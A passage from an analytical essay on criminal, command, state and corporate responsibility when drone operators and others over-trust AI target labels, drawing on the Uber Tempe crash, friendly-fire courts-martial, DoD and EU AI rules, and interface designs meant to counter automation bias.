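By analogy, the drone operator could argue that the court should ignore the luggage they never saw. But an eye test is not normally dangerous, while the operator knew that a missile would probably kill the people in the vehicle. They also knew that the label might be wrong, and how much this matters would depend on how often such labels were wrong.

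Suppose that the video clearly showed the luggage and that the operator had time to examine it. The likely outcomes under the different standards would be:

| Before approving the attack, the operator | Attack on civilians (ICC) | Recklessness offence | Negligence offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the feed or thought about the risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Remembered a warning but didn't bother to open the feed | Not guilty | Guilty if they knew the risk was serious | Probably guilty |
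| Searched the video but saw what the label led them to expect | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Recognised the luggage but trusted the software | Not guilty | Guilty if they knew the risk was unjustified | Guilty without good reason to trust the software |
| Knew that the car was civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

### The Uber safety driver

One well-known criminal case concerned inattention to automation, though on a road rather than in a war. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

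The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The Board called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency.

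In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Arizona, like the Model Penal Code, requires a gross deviation from reasonable care for criminal negligence. Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at work messages. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

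Because of Vasquez's plea, no court decided whether complacency made her less guilty. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge required, but to an offence that doesn't require a death. Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial, so the deal is weak evidence of how a jury would have seen her.

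Vasquez's case is closer to that of an operator who stops watching the video halfway through a patrol than to that of one who reads a wrong label and believes it. She made an omission error while looking at something other than the road. The drone operator who believed the label acted on information that the army had supplied for the task, so a prosecutor would find it harder to present that mistake as plain inattention.

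Bo worries that courts will put too much responsibility on operators. She cites studies of aviation accidents in which investigators kept focusing on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She sees the same tendency in some cases involving autonomous vehicles. Vasquez was the only person charged over Herzberg's death, which fits this pattern. But prosecutors had a reason to charge her beyond her being the nearest person, since she had a clear duty to watch the road and the means to do it.

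### Dereliction of duty

Armed forces can also punish operators for breaking military rules, without proving a war crime or a homicide. Under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit dereliction of duty if they wilfully or negligently fail to perform a duty they knew or reasonably should have known they had. The prosecution needs to prove only ordinary negligence, not a gross deviation from reasonable care.

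This offence fits weak automation bias well. If orders require operators to check the video before each approval, an operator who doesn't check has failed in that duty, whatever they believed about the car. The failure counts even if the label was right, so commanders can act before anyone dies. Training can strengthen the case by showing that the operator knew about the duty.

Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out the detailed rules, someone who falls short through ineptitude is not guilty of dereliction of duty. Its example is a recruit who makes an honest effort in rifle training but cannot shoot well enough to qualify. Similarly, an operator who examined the video as instructed and missed the luggage has a good defence.

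The penalties for negligent dereliction are light compared with those for homicide. The Manual's maximum is three months' confinement, or 18 months if the dereliction causes death or serious injury. Relatives of the dead might find this insulting, but it may be a fairer response to a careless mistake than a war crime conviction.

American forces have used the charge of dereliction of duty after friendly-fire deaths. In 1995, a court-martial acquitted Captain Jim Wang, who was supervising controllers on a radar plane when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. In 2004, an Air Force general found Major Harry Schmidt guilty of dereliction for a bombing that killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan. The Air Force had originally charged Schmidt with manslaughter, but he received only a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700.

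Both cases show that military law can address failures to intervene and mistaken attacks without treating them as war crimes, although neither case depended on a wrong recommendation from a machine. The weakness is that the armed force decides whom to charge. A force that gave an operator bad software and too little time may prefer to examine the operator's negligence instead of its own.

### Sentencing

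When sentencing someone, a court can consider facts that don't amount to a defence. Rule 145 of the ICC's Rules of Procedure and Evidence requires judges to consider, among other things, the degree of intent and the harm done. Mitigating circumstances include those that fall short of a full excuse, such as substantially diminished mental capacity or duress. Aggravating circumstances include abuse of power, a discriminatory motive, victims who were particularly defenceless, and other circumstances of a similar nature.

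The ICC's sentencing rules would rarely help an operator misled by a machine, because the court would already have acquitted them. An operator guilty of intentionally attacking civilians knew the targets were civilians, so the machine's label did not deceive them. The court might reduce the sentence if exhaustion or threats from superiors influenced the decision to attack, but neither is automation bias.

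Training about automation bias is not on the list of aggravating circumstances. Judges could still treat it as similar to those listed, but they would need to explain why knowing about the bias made the crime worse. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the absence of a mitigating factor can't count as an aggravating one. By that reasoning, a trained operator may be unable to cite ignorance of the bias in mitigation, but that alone should not increase the sentence.

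Automation bias would matter more in sentencing for negligence. A court could give a shorter sentence to an operator who had glanced at the video during the tenth hour of a shift than to one who had ignored it at the start. Coco suggests that if lawmakers create offences with a lower mental element, those offences could also carry lower sentences than intentional crimes.

### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them. This might seem to cover a commander who knew that operators were approving labels without looking.

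But a commander can be responsible under Article 28 only if the forces committed a crime. If the operator honestly mistook the car for a military vehicle, there was no war crime. Both Coco and Heller recognise this obstacle. The operator's automation bias can therefore protect the commander as well as the operator, even if the commander encouraged it.

A commander who knows that a car is civilian and lets an unsuspecting operator destroy it may still be guilty of a crime. Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if the other person is not criminally responsible.

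The law is less clear about commanders who know only how often the software is wrong. If 5 per cent of its labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one label in a batch of 100 is wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4 per cent. A commander who orders attacks on all 100 targets can be nearly certain that at least one will hit civilians.

A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander did not know that any particular target was civilian, and that the crime requires civilians to be the intended object of an attack. The defence's argument fits the wording of the elements better. But the same figures would be strong evidence of recklessness if the commander could have reduced the errors by ordering another check.

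### Proposals to close the gap

Coco reports that the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has proposed a separate crime of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". Courts could then punish commanders who accept a high error rate, without calling them intentional killers of civilians. The crime would be less useful against operators, because the most biased ones may not notice the risk.

A negligence offence would cover those operators. Coco thinks lawmakers should consider one, or even strict liability, which requires no particular state of mind. He suggests that either might encourage operators to take more care, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is disputed.

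A more serious problem with strict liability is that an operator could do everything right and still be guilty. This could happen if the video had shown a vehicle with no sign of being civilian. Operators could protect themselves only by approving fewer attacks, even when the label was right and holding fire was dangerous.

Scharf and Bazzy also reject strict liability. They argue that it would remove the fault requirement from crimes that involve serious moral wrong, and would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. They doubt that states would agree to this, and cite a concern that negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

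Some scholars have looked for a solution that doesn't require a new treaty. According to Scharf and Bazzy, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake rely on a Yugoslavia tribunal doctrine that can make members of a joint criminal enterprise guilty of other members' foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that the doctrine isn't really strict liability, because the crimes must be foreseeable. They add that the ICC has never applied it, and that the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia found that it was not part of customary international law in 1975.

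Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes presuming that commanders were reckless if they authorised or failed to prevent the use of a high-risk AI decision-support system, unless they can show that they used it with due diligence. This is practical because commanders are more likely than outsiders to know how they tested the software and how much time they gave operators. It also puts pressure on people who can improve the conditions that encourage automation bias.

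A presumption of recklessness would be hard to introduce at the ICC. Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof or "onus of rebuttal". Recklessness is also not normally enough for a conviction there, so presuming it would achieve little unless states changed the mental element too. National lawmakers could adopt a narrower rule, such as penalties for commanders who fail to keep records of testing and human review.

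Scharf and Bazzy would prefer judges to adapt existing law by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to test and supervise these systems, and would be liable for violations they should have known about. Scharf and Bazzy extend the idea of a commander to operators, so the person who approves the drone's request could be liable for negligently supervising the software.

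This would be a much bigger change than they suggest. Command responsibility requires subordinates who commit crimes, and software has no mens rea. Coco describes a theory by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias that a "crime" can mean a prohibited act even if nobody is culpable for it, but he notes that no case law supports it yet. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and judges might be just as reluctant to extend the definition of a subordinate.

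Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", so that people who contribute to their use can be liable as accessories. They base this on *Katanga*, in which the ICC convicted a militia leader of contributing to crimes that others committed. On their reading, the court found it enough that he was aware such crimes were likely. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) instead reads the case as a refusal to base guilt on foreseeability or the acceptance of risk.

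The second reading is more convincing. The form of liability in *Katanga* requires a group with a common purpose, and a person who contributes either to further the group's criminal aims or knowing that it intends to commit the crime. The fighters Katanga helped to arm planned to attack the civilians in the village of Bogoro. An operator who believes a wrong label has no such plan, and neither does the software, so there is no criminal purpose for others to contribute to. Scharf and Bazzy are also inconsistent about the mental element. They first require that people knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely, but later include people who only "should have known" that they were helping a system bypass legal safeguards.

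Bo expects courts to deal more with failures to supervise and with foreseeable risks, because humans increasingly oversee attacks instead of carrying them out. She wants the law to reflect how control is spread among everyone who shapes a targeting system, though she doesn't propose a single new offence. This aim is sensible, but it leaves open how much each person must have known before a court can convict them.

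Heller doubts that machines create a special problem. The law already lets soldiers go unpunished when they honestly mistake an ambulance for a tank, so he thinks a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers. He also argues that involving more people can make it easier to find someone who knew about a risk. For example, a programmer may know that a weapon confuses police and military uniforms even if the officer using it doesn't.

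Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that comparing human errors with machine errors makes little sense when many mistakes involve both. Automation bias supports her second point. If an operator would have recognised the car without the label, neither the operator nor the software alone accounts for the attack.

It is also unclear whether to measure Heller's gap by the number of mistaken attacks that a recklessness law cannot punish or by their share of all mistaken attacks. Suppose that soldiers without software make 100 mistaken attacks, 20 of them reckless. With software, they make 40, only two of them reckless, because people who trust the software's labels rarely notice a risk. The number that the law cannot punish falls from 80 to 38, so fewer civilians die without anyone being liable. But the share rises from 80 to 95 per cent, so the relatives of those who do die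 are less likely to see anyone convicted.

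## Who is responsible when the system's design invites the bias?

Before the drone operator approved the attack, other people had decided what the screen would show, how many requests would arrive each hour and how much trouble a refusal would cause. If those decisions made the mistake likely, the people who made them may share the blame for it, even if no court could convict them of a crime.

### How design produces the bias

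The designer decides whether the software describes a vehicle or recommends what to do about it. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested the difference with 27 pilots flying simulated approaches in icy conditions. A third had a display that reported the icing, a third had one that recommended a response, and the rest had neither. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the display that recommended a response did the most harm. A designer whose software prompts the operator to approve firing has chosen the riskier kind of display.

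Designers can also hide how unsure the software is. Classification software commonly gives each possible label a score and displays only the winner, so a vehicle that scores 51 for military and 49 for civilian looks the same as one that scores 99 to 1. In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw a constantly updated estimate of an icing aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A buyer can require such an estimate in the contract. Testers then have to check that the estimate is accurate, for instance that about nine out of ten vehicles that score 90 for military are military.

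Approving an attack may take one button press, while refusing it takes several steps. The designer chose this, but a buyer who tests the interface before paying for it will almost certainly notice. The imbalance is greatest with a human on the loop, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. If a weapon can run either this way or in a mode that requires the operator's approval, as the Patriot can, a commander may make the choice.

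Commanders and their staff also write the rules about paperwork. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if people have to justify at length every recommendation they reject, but never one they accept, disagreeing becomes burdensome and they gradually stop. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an American order from September 2026 with a similar imbalance. Officials who reject a request about defences against drones must sign an explanation, and the article mentions no such duty for those who approve one. The order is not about operators who disagree with a machine, and its rule may be sensible when delay could get soldiers killed. But the same rule in a targeting office would encourage analysts to approve recommendations.

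Finally, commanders decide how many people check how many targets, within the limits of the staff their superiors give them. Suppose an analyst has to review 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, which allows two minutes for each, and every refusal requires a 20-minute report. If one target in ten is wrong, as officers reportedly found with Lavender, rejecting all 30 wrong ones would fill the whole shift and leave no time to look at the rest. Whoever set these numbers made sure that the analyst would approve wrong targets, even though nobody ordered it. A somewhat lighter load would leave time to check but still reward trusting the software.

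### What the designers could foresee

People who defend the operator often argue that the mistake was predictable, because almost anyone who spends months in front of such a screen will eventually approve a wrong label. If so, the people who built, bought and fielded the system could have predicted it too. They had decades of published research to draw on, and they didn't have to make their decisions in 30 seconds, as the operator did when asked to approve a request to fire.

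They could also see a pattern that no single operator could. Suppose 100 operators each handle 200 labels a year, 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, and operators miss half of the wrong ones. Each operator then approves about one wrong label a year and may never find out. The force as a whole approves about 100, which someone could discover by examining its records.

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) makes a similar argument about weapons whose behaviour nobody can fully predict because they keep learning in use. He holds that politicians and commanders who deploy such a weapon are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, about the danger. He argues that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. The argument is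 easier to apply to automation bias, because an army can measure how often its operators accept wrong labels before it deploys the system.

However, being able to predict a harm does not by itself put someone at fault for it. Every carmaker can predict that people will die in its cars. American courts in product liability cases often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and this is also a good moral test. Moving the drone's video next to the label would be easy, but delaying every attack by ten minutes might get soldiers under fire killed. Even if accurate software leads to fewer wrongful attacks overall, an army is at fault if it ignores an easy change that could have prevented half of the remaining ones.

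The knowledge needed to foresee the harm may also be spread across several people. The designer knows the software's weaknesses but may have assumed that analysts would spend five minutes on each target. The commander who gives them 20 seconds may never have seen the test results. Each can truthfully say that the danger was not apparent from what they knew. This is a reason to make someone responsible for combining what they know, and Miller notes that institutions can create new moral responsibilities by attaching duties to particular roles. A tester could be required to try the system with tired operators at the pace the commander intends, and have the authority to keep it out of service if the operators accept too many wrong labels.

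### Does their blame reduce the operator's?

The designer's blame does not by itself reduce the operator's, because the operator's excuse depends on what the operator was able to do. Suppose the designer put the video feed behind so many menus that the operator couldn't reach it in the 30 seconds available. The operator has a strong excuse. The excuse would be equally strong if the designer had done everything right but lightning had damaged the equipment and made the video just as hard to reach, although nobody would then be to blame for the problem.

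The designer can also be badly at fault without this doing much to reduce the operator's blame. Suppose a company left out the confidence score to make its product look more impressive, but the video was open beside the label and the operator had ten minutes to look at it. The company behaved disgracefully, and the operator who never glanced at the video is still to blame, perhaps slightly less than if the screen had shown a confidence score of 51.

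Bad design reduces the operator's blame to the extent that it took away a fair chance to catch the error. If it only made the error tempting, it mostly means that someone else is to blame as well. Many real designs do both. For example, an operator who must write a 20-minute report for every refusal can still refuse once, but not 30 times in a shift. That requirement is a good excuse for failing to catch every error, but a poor one for a single careless approval.

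### Crumple zones and buffers

Even if several people deserve blame, the operator may receive nearly all of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

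One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. Other readings, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, suggested that it was open, but the operators explained them away. Part of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators had made serious mistakes, but it also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

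Elish's cases show that people can blame the wrong person, but not how often this happens. Her term "moral crumple zone" applies only if the person had little control, which an inquiry has to establish first. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, could have prevented the death by watching the road, so the term fits her poorly. A weapon operator with clear video and plenty of time is in a similar position.

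In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, warned that the interface of a weapon system can act as a "moral buffer", which distances users from the consequences of their actions and lets them feel that the machine is responsible. Unlike Elish's concept, which is about how others see the operator, the moral buffer is about how operators see themselves. Both can apply to the same attack, for example when a drone operator feels that the software chose the target but the public believes that the operator did.

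There is some evidence that people use machines in this way. Some of Skitka's students felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it anyway, because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. They didn't overestimate the software, so this was not automation bias. They expected it to protect them from blame, the opposite of what Elish describes.

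Experiments on how observers assign blame give each side some support. In studies published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, people blamed the machine less. Automation bias always involves mistakes by both the machine and the human, so this result suggests that the public may blame the machine too little in these cases.

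Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The figure was 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but about 73 per cent when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has good reason to agree whenever the AI reports a bleed. If military investigators reason as these jurors did, they will encourage operators to agree with their systems in the same way.

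### What the rules require

Several current rules mention human judgment over weapons, and a few mention automation bias by name. Most of them cover what should happen in much more detail than who is responsible if it doesn't.

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces to November 2012. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. These duties fall on the people who develop and buy weapons. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

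The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts weapons that can attack only targets an operator has selected. This exemption is a weakness because a drone that always needs approval could escape review on the grounds that a human checks its targets, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that check. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is also unclear how far a policy on weapons covers decision-support systems such as Maven, which recommend targets but don't fire at them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive has no specific protocols for testing AI.

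In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September. Its stated aims for the update include AI systems that respect the chain of command, but the order does not mention helping operators catch the software's mistakes. Until a new version is public, the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon asks of designers.

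A Senate committee has proposed more concrete rules. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, weapons would have to let operators supervise them and stop an attack, give controllers adequate data for monitoring, and keep records of how they selected targets. Such records would help an inquiry find out what the operator could have seen. But a weapon could satisfy all these rules and still encourage automation bias by displaying a single label, with no sign of uncertainty, above a large button. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

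Existing guidelines are also hard to enforce. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, an army cannot discover that its operators approve nearly everything. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

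British policy is more specific about who should be held responsible. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, calls for clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their lifetimes. JSP 936, a more detailed set of rules from 2024, makes designated senior officers responsible for overseeing AI in their parts of the ministry. This could make it harder for everyone to blame someone else, though a designated officer could still become a crumple zone too.

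A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 says training should help personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't binding, and it treats the bias as a problem for training rather than design.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that the states agreed on a principle that humans must retain responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The life cycle includes design and testing, so the principle covers more people than the operator, but it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among them. The group of experts leading the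 talks had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to report on elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The clearest legal rule on automation bias, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, doesn't apply to weapons, because the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The article will require the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

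Article 14 has a flaw even as a model for military law. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have questioned whether a duty to make people aware of the bias can address its causes in a system's design and conditions of use. Training people about the bias reduced errors but did not eliminate them, which supports their doubt. A rule that limited how many wrong recommendations typical users accept in realistic tests would be harder to write, but it would put the burden on the people who can change the interface.

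### Who pays for the mistake

Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may have to compensate the victims if those acts break the laws of war, even if no individual is found guilty. Bo and colleagues explain that this responsibility covers any agent whose conduct the law attributes to the state, during a weapon's development as well as its use. An inquiry into the state's responsibility therefore doesn't have to decide whether the operator, the tester or the commander made the decisive mistake.

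Anyone who holds the state responsible still has to show that it broke a rule, and Bo and colleagues say it can be hard to establish whether an unintended attack broke one. If the army gave the operator ten seconds and a blurred image, it may have failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. If it provided a good system and the operator simply missed the luggage, the mistake was an honest one, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake is a violation. Victims also have trouble finding a court, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries. The American settlement with the Iran Air families came after Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice.

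In *War torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of the laws of war that no human intended or recklessly risked, and that nobody should face criminal punishment for these. She proposes holding the state liable for them as "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and it needn't involve a crime. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

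Her proposal would suit many cases of automation bias, because victims could receive compensation even when the operator's belief was honest. It would also give the state a financial reason to improve the system. If an army expected to pay for 100 wrongful attacks a year, better screens and more analysts might look cheap. But states would have to agree to it, and those that use the most advanced weapons would pay the most. Compensation also can't replace blame when an operator never bothered to look.

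Companies that make weapons have even less to fear from the victims. Relatives of people who died on the Iran Air flight sued both the United States and the companies that had built the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. It reasoned that in combat, the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against, even by mistake, and that the companies could not be liable either. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), contractors can also avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned about dangers that the government didn't know of. A company whose own tests showed that people accept most of its software's errors therefore has good reason to tell the buyer. If the buyer then fields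 the system unchanged, more of the moral responsibility falls on the buyer.

In a road case, by contrast, a jury divided the fault between the driver and the carmaker. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla replied that he was to blame, partly because his foot on the accelerator had overridden the cruise control.

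In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found in *Benavides v. Tesla* that Tesla had sold a car with a defective design and failed to warn about its dangers. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

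Moral blame isn't a fixed total to be divided among the parties, though the jury's percentages may suggest it is. Courts need percentages to divide a loss that has to be paid for only once. They don't show that McGee would have been to blame for everything if Tesla had designed the car better, or that he was only two-thirds as blameworthy as a driver with no Autopilot. The punitive damages are closer to a judgment of blame, and the jury imposed them on Tesla even though it thought McGee was more at fault for the crash.

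McGee's case also differs from the drone operator's. Like Vasquez, he had taken his eyes off the road, and he had chosen to use Autopilot, whereas soldiers can't choose their software. If a jury could hold a carmaker partly responsible for how a distracted customer used its product, the case for holding an army partly responsible is stronger, because the army chose the product, the training and the working hours.

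### Designing for doubt

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two design changes that would make people stop and think before accepting a recommendation, which they call "epistemic friction". One is a reflection machine, a tool that shows the user questions instead of answers. Before a drone operator could approve an attack, it might show "What other kind of vehicle could this be?" or "Which details in the video don't fit the label?"

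They argue that such a tool carries less risk of automation bias than other software because it asks questions instead of supplying facts. This is only partly convincing. An operator might assume that anything the tool doesn't ask about is fine, which would be an omission error caused by the tool itself. They accept that users may also come to treat the questions as a formality, and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on the user's answers.

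The other change is to build in defeaters, which are signals that something may be wrong with a recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or reasoning behind it, for example by warning that the software performs badly in dust. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, for example by highlighting the luggage on the roof. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters counter automation bias better. But the case of the school in Minab called for an undercutting defeater, to warn that the target data were old. The check that Palantir reportedly added to Maven afterwards seems to be an undercutting one.

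If the software can recognise the luggage and present it as a rebutting defeater, it is also odd that it didn't take the luggage into account before labelling the vehicle. The warning is most useful if it comes from a separate source, such as another program that looks only for signs of civilian use.

Too many warnings can be as bad as none. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a defeater appears for 80 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the correct ones. It will appear for 16 wrong labels and 49 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the warnings will be justified, and operators may learn to dismiss them. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave the question of how many warnings to show to further research.

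They cite research suggesting that reflection tools can make people think more critically, but give no figures for how many errors either change would prevent. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues offers better evidence for friction in general. In it, 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received suggestions with explanations. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An army that buys the interface its operators prefer may therefore get one that makes them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

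Changing an ingredient is also very different from approving an attack, and nobody had to hurry. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend their tools only where people have at least a little time to reflect. If the drone operator has 30 seconds and two questions take ten seconds each, only ten seconds remain for looking at the roof. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is a minute away might be safer without the questions.

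In such cases, people have to do the thinking earlier. Jovchevski and colleagues mention military research on assigning moral decisions to the stages of a mission when people have the time, knowledge and authority to make them. Before the drone takes off, a commander could ask how many civilian vehicles use the road, restrict the area the drone searches, and ensure that an unanswered request to fire expires instead of going ahead. None of this would help the operator recognise the luggage in 30 seconds, but it could reduce how often operators have to make such quick judgements.
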